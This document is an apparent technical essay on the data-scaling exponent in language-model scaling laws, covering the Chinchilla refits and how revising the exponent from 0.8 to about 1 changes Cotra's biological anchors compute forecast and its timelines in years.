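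This matters for Cotra's forecast because she extrapolated the 0.37 exponent from small models to one more than five orders of magnitude larger than any in that study. These corrections do not show whether her other figure from the same paper, the 0.74 for avoiding overfitting, is right. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that they did not tune their safeguards against overfitting as model and data size changed.

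### Deriving the exponent from the loss formula

The data exponent equals a/b, the ratio of the two loss exponents. To see why, fix the compute budget. D then equals C/(6P), so the loss depends only on model size:

L = E + A × P^(−a) + B × (6P/C)^b

A larger P shrinks the second term and enlarges the third. The loss is lowest where its slope with respect to P is zero:

−a × A × P^(−a−1) + b × B × (6/C)^b × P^(b−1) = 0

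Multiplying through by P and writing D back in gives

a × A / P^a = b × B / D^b

and solving for D gives

D = (bB / aA)^(1/b) × P^(a/b)

This is the power law D = K × P^α, with α = a/b and K = (bB/aA)^(1/b). It doesn't depend on the compute budget, so the same law holds at every level of compute. If a is larger than b, extra parameters quickly remove most of the error due to limited model size. Most of the remaining error then comes from limited data, so data has to grow faster than the model.

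Hoffmann and colleagues published this fit:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / P^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The ratio of its exponents, 1.21, conflicts with the values of about 1 from their other two methods.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. The four researchers, at Epoch AI, did not have the original measurements, so they recovered 245 of them from a figure in the paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. They set aside five runs with very little data for their size and refitted the formula to the other 240:

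L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / P^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Here the ratio is 0.95. The original fit was wrong because the fitting software stopped too early. It averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the remaining improvements too small for it to continue. A lead author on the Chinchilla paper confirmed this. Rounding added a second error. The paper's source file gives a as 0.3392 and b as 0.2849, and shortening b to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

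The table applies each set of constants to a budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, Hoffmann and colleagues' figure for Gopher.

| Fit | α = a/b | Best model size | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as published | 1.21 | 32 billion | 93 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.19 | 40 billion | 59 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.95 | 72 billion | 18 |

Only the refit agrees with the way DeepMind trained Chinchilla. Within the range of the experiments, though, the two formulas predict similar losses. For an extremely large model trained on 100 billion tokens, the unrounded original predicts a loss of 2.00 and the refit 2.01. The original attributes more of that loss to limited data and less to the unpredictability of text. This difference becomes important in extrapolation, including in forecasts that start from a target loss. Besiroglu and colleagues note in a summary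 of the work that Epoch AI had used the original constants in one such forecast.

The refit also gives a more believable estimate of uncertainty. Hoffmann and colleagues had reported a range for s of 0.454 to 0.455, so narrow that establishing it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues put s at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, so an 80 percent interval for α runs from about 0.87 to 1.04. Cotra's 0.8 lies 2.4 standard errors from the central estimate, so it is unlikely but not ruled out. For budgets of 10^26 FLOP or more, the refit is consistent with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

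Excluding five runs is a weakness of the analysis. With them included, the printed loss exponents are 0.345 and 0.452, a ratio of only 0.76. The same table gives an s of 0.512, which implies a ratio of 0.95, so the printed figures are inconsistent. Whichever figure is right, including the five runs more than doubles the standard error of b.

### Checks on the Chinchilla result

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in the 2022 paper did not match the model designs listed beside them. For all 50 models, the printed count differed from the one given by a standard formula, by 7.4 percent on average and 15.2 percent at most. The team repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and each time the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by 0.6 to 1.2 tokens per parameter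 for each tenfold increase in compute.

Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced deliberate errors into the parameter counts to see which would change the result. Multiplying every count by the same factor changes the level of the data requirement but barely changes the exponent. Adding the same number of parameters to every model affects the exponent more, because it alters small models by a larger percentage than big ones. When they shifted the counts by amounts from minus 40 million to plus 40 million, the fitted a moved from 0.199 to 0.481 while b showed no trend. With b at about 0.366, α would range from 0.54 to 1.3. Leaving out an embedding table is an error of roughly this kind, but the smallest Chinchilla model has only 42 million parameters, so the extreme cases are far larger than any plausible miscount. The study reanalyses the reconstructed 2022 data, so it tests the calculation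 but does not provide a new measurement of the exponent.

The IsoFLOP method also has a possible flaw, which Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) examine in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*. The method fits a symmetrical parabola to a loss valley that is usually asymmetrical. Under the loss formula, the valley's two sides are equally steep only if a equals b. Otherwise the parabola's lowest point misses the true minimum. A similar error arises when researchers try a range of model sizes that is not centred on the best one.

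Fitting a parabola to an asymmetric valley affects α only if the resulting error changes with the budget. The loss formula implies a valley of the same shape at every budget, apart from its depth. If researchers test the same range of sizes around each minimum, they misplace every minimum by the same factor, which changes K but not α. If their range drifts to one side as budgets grow, α changes too. The asymmetry alone looks minor for Chinchilla, since a parabola overestimates the best size by about 3 percent with the unrounded loss exponents and models from a tenth to ten times the best size. Drift could cause a larger error. Czech and colleagues propose fitting the loss formula directly, with a method that searches only over a and b and solves for the other three constants exactly.

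The formula itself is also questionable because it assumes that the errors from limited model size and limited data add without interacting. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a formula in which the two interact. On one set of training runs, the new formula's error in predicting the loss of larger models was about a third of the standard formula's (0.47 against 1.48), but the two formulas had nearly equal errors for the most distant predictions (2.32 against 2.46). If size and data do interact, the ratio a/b only approximates the data exponent.

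### The range that the evidence supports

The estimates below apply to dense language models, which use every parameter to process every token. The exponents can differ for sparse models and for data of different quality.

| Estimate | α | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, learning curves | 1.00 | 0.99–1.05 (80%) |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP | 1.04 | 0.87–1.16 (80%) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, loss formula | 0.95 | 0.87–1.04 (80%) |
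| Porian and colleagues, RefinedWeb | 1.01 | 1.00–1.04 (95%) |
| Porian and colleagues, OpenWebText2 | 0.93 | 0.85–1.04 (95%) |

A reasonable range for the exponent is 0.85 to 1.15, with the most likely value close to 1. The narrowest intervals deserve little weight because they reflect noise within one method, and estimates differ by more than that between methods. The first three rows share much of the same data, so the main independent confirmation comes from Porian and colleagues.

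Some results fall outside the range. DeepSeek found an s of 0.578 on OpenWebText2, which gives an α of 0.73, and attributed the result to the quality of the text. Porian and colleagues got an α of 0.93 on the same collection and suspect that DeepSeek's models saw the data more than once. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grew more slowly at their highest compute budgets. If that continues, α rises above 1 for larger models.

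The exponent also depends on the type of network. For multilayer perceptrons, which have a simpler design than transformers, Bachmann and colleagues measured an s of 0.35, or an α of about 1.9. The range of 0.85 to 1.15 therefore describes transformers of up to 16 billion parameters. The model Cotra had in mind would be about 19,000 times larger than the largest of these, and her exponent of 0.8 lies just below the range.

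## Rerunning the 2020 forecast with an exponent of 1

The natural correction to Cotra's forecast is to replace her exponent of 0.8 with 1. Two people did this soon after the Chinchilla paper came out. One found that the compute needed rose tenfold, and the other found that it rose about 300-fold. Most of the difference comes from how much data each assumed for models of a size developers could already train.

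### The general formula

A revision of the data law can change two things: the exponent, from α to α′, and the data requirement at the reference size P0, from D0 to D0′. The size of the future model, its speed and its horizon stay as they were. Training compute before and after the revision is then

C = F × H × D0 × (P / P0)^α

C′ = F × H × D0′ × (P / P0)^α′

Dividing the second line by the first gives

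C′ / C = (D0′ / D0) × (P / P0)^(α′ − α)

F and H cancel, so the revision multiplies the requirement by the same factor at every horizon. In orders of magnitude, the two effects add:

increase = log10(D0′ / D0) + (α′ − α) × log10(P / P0)

The first term is any change in the data requirement at the reference size, and the second is the effect of extrapolating with a different exponent.

### Hilton's tenfold increase

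The AI researcher Jacob Hilton made the simpler estimate in a comment on the blog post nostalgebraist's *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hilton wrote that if transformative models will be 100,000 times larger than current ones, they will need 10 times more compute than Cotra had estimated. This is because D0 stays the same in the formula while the exponent rises by 0.2, and 100,000 to the power 0.2 is 10. Hilton thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for anyone who relies on the neural network anchors.

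The arithmetic is right, but a factor of 100,000 is large for this forecast. Scaling GPT-3 up by that factor gives a model with 1.75 × 10^16 parameters, near the top of Cotra's range. Her central model is only about 1,700 times the size of GPT-3, and at that size, changing the exponent multiplies the requirement by 4.4.

Hilton also assumes that current models had the right amount of data for their size, which Hoffmann and colleagues disputed. At their ratio of about 21 tokens per parameter, GPT-3 should have been trained on 3.7 trillion tokens, 12 times as many as it was. This correction raises Hilton's factor from 10 to about 120, and the factor for Cotra's central model from 4.4 to 55.

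### Finnveden's 2.5 orders of magnitude

The other recalculation changed both terms. It comes from the discussion of a post in Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023), a series on predicting language models' benchmark scores from their scale. Finnveden had built a copy of Cotra's model in Guesstimate, a spreadsheet tool that calculates with probability distributions instead of single numbers, and used it to rerun the neural network anchors.

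In the copy, the exponent followed a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Finnveden changed the mean to 1 and the standard deviation to 0.1, reasoning that 1 is a more natural value and that other evidence had already pointed towards it. The copy's median data requirement for a model with one trillion parameters was 10^11.2 (about 160 billion) data points. Finnveden raised this to 21.2 trillion, Hoffmann and colleagues' estimate for a model of that size. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 orders of magnitude.

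The formula gives nearly the same answer as Finnveden's 2.5 orders of magnitude. With the reference size at one trillion parameters, D0 rises by a factor of 134, or 2.1 orders of magnitude. Cotra's central model is 300 times larger than the reference, and 300 to the power 0.2 is 3.1, which adds 0.5 orders of magnitude. The total is 2.6, a factor of about 420. The small difference is unsurprising because Finnveden rounded the result and got it by combining whole distributions.

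So if Finnveden had changed only the exponent, the requirement would have roughly tripled, whereas changing only the data for the trillion-parameter model would have raised it 134-fold.

The 5th percentile of the distribution rose by about 2 orders of magnitude and the 95th by about 3.5. This is roughly what the formula implies, because the cases that need the most compute tend to have the largest models, where the exponent matters most. The higher exponent adds nothing to the 2.1 orders of magnitude for a model of 10^12 parameters, but it adds a full order of magnitude for a model of 10^17. It therefore widens the forecast's range as well as raising its middle, even though Finnveden was more certain about the exponent.

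That extra certainty had little effect. In the original copy, the data requirement of the trillion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude. For a model 300 times larger, uncertainty about the exponent introduces an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variances of independent errors add, so the combined standard deviation is 1.58. Halving the uncertainty about the exponent while leaving the 1.5 unchanged lowers the total to 1.52.

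nostalgebraist made a related point about how surprising the Chinchilla result should have been. Cotra's distribution for the exponent was already broad and gave substantial probability to data growing in proportion to model size or faster, so the news mattered less than it had first seemed. In Finnveden's copy, that probability was about 16 percent. The total amount of data was more of a surprise. The copy gave only about a 5 percent chance that Cotra's central model would need as much data as the new median, 6.4 × 10^15 data points.

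### Whether to call it a change of exponent

Changing the reference size changes the split between the formula's two terms but not their total. The table applies the formula to Finnveden's rerun, for a model of 3 × 10^14 parameters, with four reference sizes.

| Reference size (parameters) | Data there, before | Data there, after | Orders of magnitude from D0 | Orders of magnitude from the exponent | Total |
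|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 21 | −0.3 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 1.75 × 10^11 (GPT-3) | 3.9 × 10^10 | 3.7 × 10^12 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 |
| 10^12 | 1.6 × 10^11 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 10^14 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 6.4 × 10^15 | 2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |

In the top row, the exponent appears to account for more than the whole increase because, when the law is written as D = K × P^α, K falls from 40 to 21 while the exponent rises from 0.8 to 1. The arithmetic is correct but misleading as an account of what the experiments found. The old and new laws give the same data requirement only for a model with about 23 parameters, and the Chinchilla experiments did not involve models that small. They showed that a model with tens of billions of parameters needs far more data than developers had been using. The rows for GPT-3 and for one trillion parameters reflect that finding, and in both the exponent contributes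 about a quarter of the increase or less.

The starting figure of 160 billion data points was low for a model with a trillion parameters. GPT-3 had already trained on nearly twice as much data with about a sixth of the parameters. Some of the 134-fold correction therefore makes up for the copy's low starting point rather than reflecting what the Chinchilla experiments found. The copy matches Cotra's median scaling law, but other figures in her report imply considerably more data.

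The next table shows the effect of replacing three laws, each with an exponent of 0.8, by a fixed 21.2 data points per parameter. The last column gives the model size at which the old and new laws require the same number of data points.

| Starting law | Data for 3 × 10^14 parameters, before | Increase | Orders of magnitude | Size at which the laws agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnveden's copy | 1.5 × 10^13 | 420 times | 2.6 | 23 parameters |
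| Through GPT-3's size and data | 1.2 × 10^14 | 55 times | 1.7 | 600,000 parameters |
| K = 1,700, from Cotra's video-game example | 6.5 × 10^14 | 10 times | 1.0 | 3.3 billion parameters |

With K at 1,700, "a change of exponent" is a fair description because the old and new laws agree at 3.3 billion parameters, well inside the range of models that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The whole increase comes from extrapolating to larger models. Cotra's video-game example, with 3 × 10^9 parameters, needs 6.4 × 10^10 data points under the new law, compared with 6.5 × 10^10 under hers, so her price of about $200 million doesn't change.

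The middle row is probably the best guide to the forecast as published, because its starting figure is close to the 10^14 data points that Cotra's medians imply. Moving from that figure to the Chinchilla ratio raises the requirement by 1.7 or 1.8 orders of magnitude. Finnveden's figure of 2.5 is correct for Finnveden's copy but probably overstates the effect on Cotra's own numbers.

None of these figures accounts for uncertainty about the exponent, which the experiments leave somewhere between 0.85 and 1.15. If the scaling law passes through Chinchilla's size and data, Cotra's central model needs 1.7 × 10^15 data points with an exponent of 0.85, 6 × 10^15 with 1, and 2.1 × 10^16 with 1.15. The highest figure is 12 times the lowest. Under the same assumption, raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the data requirement by only 5.3.

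### The genome, lifetime and evolution anchors

The genome anchor's model has only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, fewer than any plausible reference model, so raising the exponent alone lowers its data requirement. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 cuts the data by a factor of 4.2 if the reference model has one trillion parameters, and by a factor of 3 if the reference model is GPT-3.

When the data requirement at the reference size changes along with the exponent, the starting law determines whether the genome-sized model needs more data or less. In Finnveden's copy, the model needed 5 × 10^8 data points. At 21.2 data points per parameter, it needs 1.6 × 10^10, 32 times as many, because the 134-fold correction outweighs the effect of the exponent. Starting from the law that passes through GPT-3, the requirement increases about fourfold. With K at 1,700, it falls by about a quarter.

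The lifetime and evolution anchors do not depend on how training data scales with parameter count, so their estimates do not change. The table applies the changes from Finnveden's rerun to Cotra's published medians, using a reference size of one trillion parameters.

| Anchor | Published median (FLOP) | Exponent changed only | Exponent and reference data changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 10^28 | 10^28 |
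| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 3 × 10^31 | 4 × 10^33 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 7 × 10^32 | 10^35 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 9 × 10^34 | 1.3 × 10^37 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 3 × 10^38 | 4 × 10^40 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10^41 | 10^41 |

The exponent has only a modest effect on the combined forecast. Changing it alone raises the compute requirement by an average of 0.26 orders of magnitude, a factor of less than two, when each anchor's change is weighted by the probability Cotra gave that anchor. Changing the reference data as well brings the average increase to 1.9 orders of magnitude.

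After both changes, the long horizon and evolution medians differ by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1,000 in Cotra's report, so even a small reduction in the evolution anchor would now reverse their order. Cotra had considered lowering the evolution anchor because human engineers could probably improve on natural selection in some simple ways, such as using smaller populations. She left it unchanged partly because a lower figure would have put it below the long horizon anchor, which seemed odd to her because the evolution hypothesis assumes a less efficient search than today's training methods.

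Even where a compute estimate stays the same, the new exponent can shorten the horizon it allows. Cotra suggests that one way to use 10^41 FLOP would be to train a model with about 10^18 parameters that performs about 10^18 FLOP per subjective second. That much compute allows a horizon of nearly four months under the law in Finnveden's copy, but only 80 minutes under the new law.

Applying Cotra's reasoning again would also change the weights. With a horizon of one second, her central model would need about 15 times the lifetime anchor's median compute under the old law and about 6,400 times under the new one, which strengthens her doubts about that anchor. The short horizon anchor becomes slightly more credible, because less of its probability now falls on amounts of compute that companies could already afford.

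### A much wider range of exponents

Everything so far assumes that the exponent for language models applies to a transformative model. In the Epoch AI post *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, Pablo Villalobos collected exponents measured on other kinds of task and found that they often differed widely. In the discussion of the post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo read the range as roughly 0.3 to 1.6 and tried to work out what it would mean for Cotra's forecast.

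Kokotajlo started from a median requirement of 10^35 FLOP. Dividing by 10^16 FLOP per subjective second and by 10^5 seconds per data point left 10^14 data points. Kokotajlo suggested that an exponent of 0.3 would roughly halve the number of zeros, giving 10^7 data points, and that an exponent of 1.6 would raise the figure to about 10^24. That put the uncertainty at around 15 orders of magnitude, which seemed a good reason to look for another way of forecasting. Kokotajlo described this as mental arithmetic and asked whether it was right.

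The calculation has the same flaw as changing α without recomputing K. If a law gives 10^14 data points for Cotra's central model at an exponent of 0.8, then with K fixed it gives about 10^7 at an exponent of 0.3 and 4 × 10^25 at 1.6, close to Kokotajlo's figures. In effect, the estimate extrapolates from a one-parameter model across more than 14 orders of magnitude in size.

The range is far smaller than 15 orders of magnitude if the extrapolation starts from a model size for which we know something about the data requirement. If a trillion-parameter model needs 21.2 trillion data points, Cotra's central model needs between 1.2 × 10^14 and 1.9 × 10^17, a spread of 3.2 orders of magnitude. The spread is 4.2 orders of magnitude with GPT-3 as the reference and 4.7 with Chinchilla, so the uncertainty is still large.

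Villalobos accepted the arithmetic but doubted that the range of exponents was really so wide. The measurements were noisy, and those from a 2020 study by Henighan and colleagues probably did not reflect the best use of compute, since the early results for language had not. Villalobos thought it more than 50 percent likely that data grows in proportion to model size, partly for theoretical reasons. For some simple networks and training problems, the error falls with the square root of the number of parameters and with the square root of the amount of data. In the loss formula, a and b are then both one half, so their ratio, the data exponent, is 1.

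Villalobos's main objection was that even if the exponent is exactly 1, a forecaster still has to know the horizon, the number of seconds of experience that go into each data point, which Kokotajlo had put at 10^5. One way to find it is to fit scaling laws to the task itself, but this takes a lot of experimentation and tuning, and even OpenAI made mistakes when it measured scaling laws for language. Villalobos thought that only a handful of organisations could do it accurately, and only for training methods that already exist.

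The alternative is to reason about how long the feedback in a task takes to arrive, which probably gives too high an answer. A business decision can take months or years to show results, but someone learning to run a company gets much of the useful feedback far sooner. Nobody knows, though, how to break such a task into shorter ones or how much weight to give each part. Training also mixes horizons. A language model first learns to predict text, with a horizon of one token, and may then learn from human ratings of its answers, which arguably involves a longer horizon. Villalobos suggested estimating the compute for each phase separately but had not tested the idea.

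The choice of horizon adds more uncertainty than the exponent, since Cotra's horizons span nine orders of magnitude and exponents from 0.3 to 1.6 produce a spread of only three to five. Moving the exponent from 0.8 to 1 accounts for about half an order of magnitude when the reference is a trillion-parameter model. Villalobos doubted that anyone could improve much on Cotra's approach of spreading probability across short, medium and long horizons, but leaned towards the shorter ones because researchers had already turned many long-horizon problems into short-horizon training tasks. Kokotajlo had somewhat more confidence in the scaling laws but agreed that long-horizon tasks might need less data than the formula implies, and gave this as a large part of the reason for expecting transformative AI much sooner than Cotra did.

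## What the exponent is worth in years

When new experiments raise a compute threshold, the forecast date moves back by the time developers need to make up the difference:

delay in years = shift in orders of magnitude / log10(g)

Here g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. Each extra order of magnitude of effective compute takes one year if g is 10 and 3.3 years if g is 2.

### Effective compute

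Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new training method reaches a given level of ability with a third of the compute, a developer who uses the same amount of compute as before gets a result that would have taken three times as much with the old method. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines the term this way and counts better training data as well as better algorithms. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gives an example in which one FLOP with 2025 software is worth ten with 2020 software.

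Physical compute is in turn the product of spending and the FLOP a dollar buys. Growth factors multiply, so their logarithms add. In Cotra's forecast, spending after 2025 doubles every two years, which adds 0.15 orders of magnitude a year, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, which adds 0.12. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, and a halving time of 2.5 years adds another 0.12. The total is 0.39 orders of magnitude a year, or growth of about 2.5 times annually.

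### Years of delay for each shift

The table converts four estimates of the increase in required compute into years. Changing only the exponent, with a trillion-parameter reference model, raises the requirement by 0.5 orders of magnitude. Hilton estimated an increase of 1 order of magnitude, moving from GPT-3's data to the Chinchilla ratio gives 1.7, and Finnveden's rerun gave 2.5.

| Yearly growth of effective compute | 0.5 orders | 1 order | 1.7 orders | 2.5 orders |
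|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Cotra's rates after 2025) | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| 3.6 times | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 10.7 times | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 1.8 times (Cotra's rates, spending at its ceiling) | 2.0 | 3.9 | 6.7 | 9.9 |
| 1.4 times (the same, with no algorithmic savings left) | 3.8 | 7.5 | 12.8 | 18.8 |

The growth rates come from Scott Alexander's retrospective *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, which gives 3.6 as the rate forecasters expected and 10.7 as the rate that occurred.

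The last two rows matter for Cotra's forecast. If American GDP was $21 trillion in 2020 and grows at 3 percent a year, spending on the largest run reaches her ceiling of 1 percent of GDP in about 2042. Her median date of 2052 falls after that, so the slower rate determines how far a change in the requirement moves it.

Cotra also assumed a limit on algorithmic savings. For the medium horizon anchor, they halve the compute requirement every two years but can save no more than three orders of magnitude in total. At a steady pace, they would reach that limit by about 2040. After that, only cheaper hardware and economic growth add to effective compute. On these assumptions, the anchor's median requirement becomes affordable in about 2044. Raising the requirement by one order of magnitude moves the date to 2051, and raising it by 2.5 orders moves it to 2062. At the rates Cotra assumed for the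 late 2020s, the 2.5-order increase would have added only 6.4 years.

### Current growth rates

Computing power is growing faster than Cotra expected. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reports several measures from 2026:

- The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.
- The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3 times a year.
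- Spending on compute is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times a year at OpenAI. Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026.

None of these figures directly measures the size of the largest training run, but physical growth of 3.6 times a year lies within their range. Developers' compute can grow faster than the world's supply of chips only while their share of that supply increases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, which leaves room for some years of faster growth.

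The rate of software progress is much harder to estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted an extended version of the Chinchilla loss formula to 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, compute efficiency grew about 2.7-fold a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

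Later estimates vary even more. Epoch AI collected estimates whose error bars together run from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. The essay's best guess, which includes the later stages of training, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. It calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", because researchers often don't know how much compute a model used and benchmarks rarely stay useful for long.

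For the data exponent, though, even this much uncertainty makes little difference. If physical compute grows 3.6 times a year, a shift of 2.5 orders of magnitude delays the forecast by 2.9 years when software improves twofold a year, 1.6 years when it improves tenfold, and 1.1 years when it improves fiftyfold.

### Davidson's model and its report card

Davidson's model, like Cotra's, starts from a compute requirement. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Davidson set that requirement with the biological anchors method and then added the effect of AI systems that do AI research. The model divides research and the rest of the economy into tasks. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the tasks, which speeds up work on both chips and algorithms. Davidson's starting estimate was that full automation would take 10^36 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and the model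 reached that point in about 2040.

In 2025, John Crox compared the model's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. Davidson's settings implied that effective compute would grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year, whereas the measurements suggested a factor of about 12. When Crox put the faster growth into the model, allowing for some later slowdown, the forecast date for full automation moved from 2040 to late 2034.

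Crox then also changed the compute requirement. He judged that the best models of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks, and estimated that training them took about 10^27 effective FLOP. Davidson had estimated that automating all tasks would take roughly six orders of magnitude more compute than automating 1 percent of them. Starting from the 2024 models, Crox put the requirement at 2 × 10^32 FLOP, 3.7 orders of magnitude below Davidson's. With the original growth rates, this change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032. With both changes, the central scenario reached full automation in late 2028, and Crox gave 2030 as the mean across scenarios.

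These runs offer a rough check on the conversion from compute to years. At the old growth rates, the lower requirement moved the forecast about eight years earlier, or 2.2 years for each order of magnitude. At the new rates, it moved the forecast about six years earlier, or 1.6 years for each order of magnitude. Growth of 12 times a year would imply only one year for each, and the difference is partly because Crox assumed that growth would slow.

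Crox's requirement also has no data exponent. It starts from what existing models can do, so a new measurement of α would not change it.

### Two errors in opposite directions

Alexander uses Crox's comparison to explain why Cotra's forecast now looks about twenty years too late compared with current forecasts. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of compute but badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected algorithms to become 30 percent more efficient each year, but the actual gain was about 200 percent.

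Alexander traces Cotra's low figure to her main source, OpenAI's study of image recognition. Later research found that measured progress can differ by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. Matching a 2012 image classifier was easy by the time of the study, so it left less room for improvement than frontier tasks do.

Alexander's comparison of 3.6 with 10.7 probably understates the error in the forecast growth rate. He uses 3.6 both for the total growth that Cotra and Davidson expected and for the growth in physical compute that Epoch AI measured. But Cotra's own rates after 2025 multiply to about 2.5, as do Davidson's in Crox's account. If the expected total was 3.6, underestimating algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap, measured in orders of magnitude. If it was 2.5, that share falls to a little over half, and underestimating the growth in physical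 compute accounts for the rest.

Alexander also reports that Crox's recalculation gives 2030, without mentioning the lower requirement. Growth rates alone took the model only to late 2034.

We can compare the growth error with the data error using the medium horizon anchor. Its median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP is 7.9 orders of magnitude above the 4 × 10^26 FLOP that Cotra thought a developer could afford in 2025. The table shows how many years after 2025 it takes to close that gap, ignoring the ceilings on spending and algorithms.

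| Requirement | Growth of 2.5 times a year | Growth of 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| Exponent changed only (0.5 orders higher) | 21.4 | 8.1 |
| Exponent and reference data changed (2.5 orders higher) | 26.5 | 10.1 |

Correcting the growth rate makes the forecast date more than 12 years earlier. Correcting the exponent makes it a little over one year later, or about six years later if the reference data changes too. Updating Cotra's forecast in 2022 with only the Chinchilla result would therefore have made the date less accurate, even though it corrected a wrong input.

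The growth error is larger because faster growth in effective compute shortens the time needed for every one of the 7.9 orders of magnitude in the gap, whereas a new exponent adds only a fraction of an order. If the reference model has a trillion parameters, the exponent would have to be about 6 to cancel the growth error and restore the original date, but the highest value anyone has proposed for this forecast is 1.6.

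In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra noted that data should grow in proportion to model size, not as its 0.8 power. That change alone would have delayed her forecast, but she moved her median from 2050 to 2040. A commenter on the post asked whether she still thought algorithmic efficiency took 2.5 years to double, since Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI had suggested that newer data pointed to one year. With a one-year doubling time and her other rates unchanged, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.7 a year.

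### Whether Chinchilla is algorithmic progress

The Chinchilla result meets the usual definition of algorithmic progress, because a developer who follows it can reach the same loss with less compute.

To measure the gain, Ho and colleagues found the lowest loss possible for each compute budget under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, then calculated how much compute a developer following the Chinchilla law would need to match it. The reduction in compute was 1.75-fold at GPT-2's scale and fourfold at the scale of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) made a similar calculation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and got 3.7-fold at 2023 compute levels.

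Both calculations assume that developers had been following the older law. This assumption has some support, since GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on only 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter. But Gundlach and colleagues point out that nobody knows which law many other models followed. A developer who was already using 20 tokens per parameter would have gained nothing from switching.

The gain is also a single step, because developers can't adopt the better split twice. If a measured trend includes that step, extending the trend assumes that further discoveries of the same size will keep arriving. Ho and colleagues' trend implies a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, or a factor of 3.0 a year. Removing a 3.7-fold step would lower the rate modestly, to a factor of 2.6 a year.

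### Counting the same gain twice

Davidson describes lowering the compute requirement and raising the amount of effective compute available as equivalent ways to include better software in a forecast. A forecaster has to choose one, because using both would count the same improvement twice. A threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and growth in effective compute would rise from 10.7 to 32 times a year. A shift of 2.5 orders of magnitude would then seem to delay the forecast date by 1.7 years instead of 2.4.

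With Chinchilla, the mistake is harder to spot because one adjustment raises the compute estimate and the other lowers it. Suppose a forecaster raises the data requirement of Cotra's central model to the Chinchilla ratio, then reduces the compute estimate 3.7-fold because developers now train more efficiently. That reduction applies only if developers train a smaller model on more data, but the higher data requirement assumes they keep the model at 3 × 10^14 parameters, so the forecast relies on incompatible assumptions.

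A 3.7-fold saving is 0.57 orders of magnitude, so the mistake would bring the date forward by about 1.5 years at Cotra's growth rates, or about seven months with growth of 10.7 times a year. This is much smaller than the full correction of 2.5 orders of magnitude, but slightly larger than the effect of changing the exponent alone. A forecaster who made this mistake could conclude that the new exponent had no effect on the date.

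Whether a published rate of progress includes the Chinchilla gain depends on how researchers measured that rate. If they tracked how much compute models need to reach a fixed level of performance, the rate includes the gain, because a better split between model size and data lowers the compute needed. Ho and colleagues' main estimate should mostly exclude it. Their formula takes each model's actual size and amount of data as inputs, so it attributes the benefit of extra data to the data and only the remaining improvement to the passage of time.

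The safest procedure is to include the Chinchilla result in the data requirement, keep the other efficiency gains since 2020 in the algorithmic term, and use a rate of algorithmic progress from a method that holds the split between parameters and data fixed.

### When algorithmic gains depend on compute

Effective compute treats algorithms and hardware as separate factors, which assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with old and new designs. Most of the design changes saved less than half the compute, and all the changes made to transformers since 2017 had little effect on how performance improved with scale.

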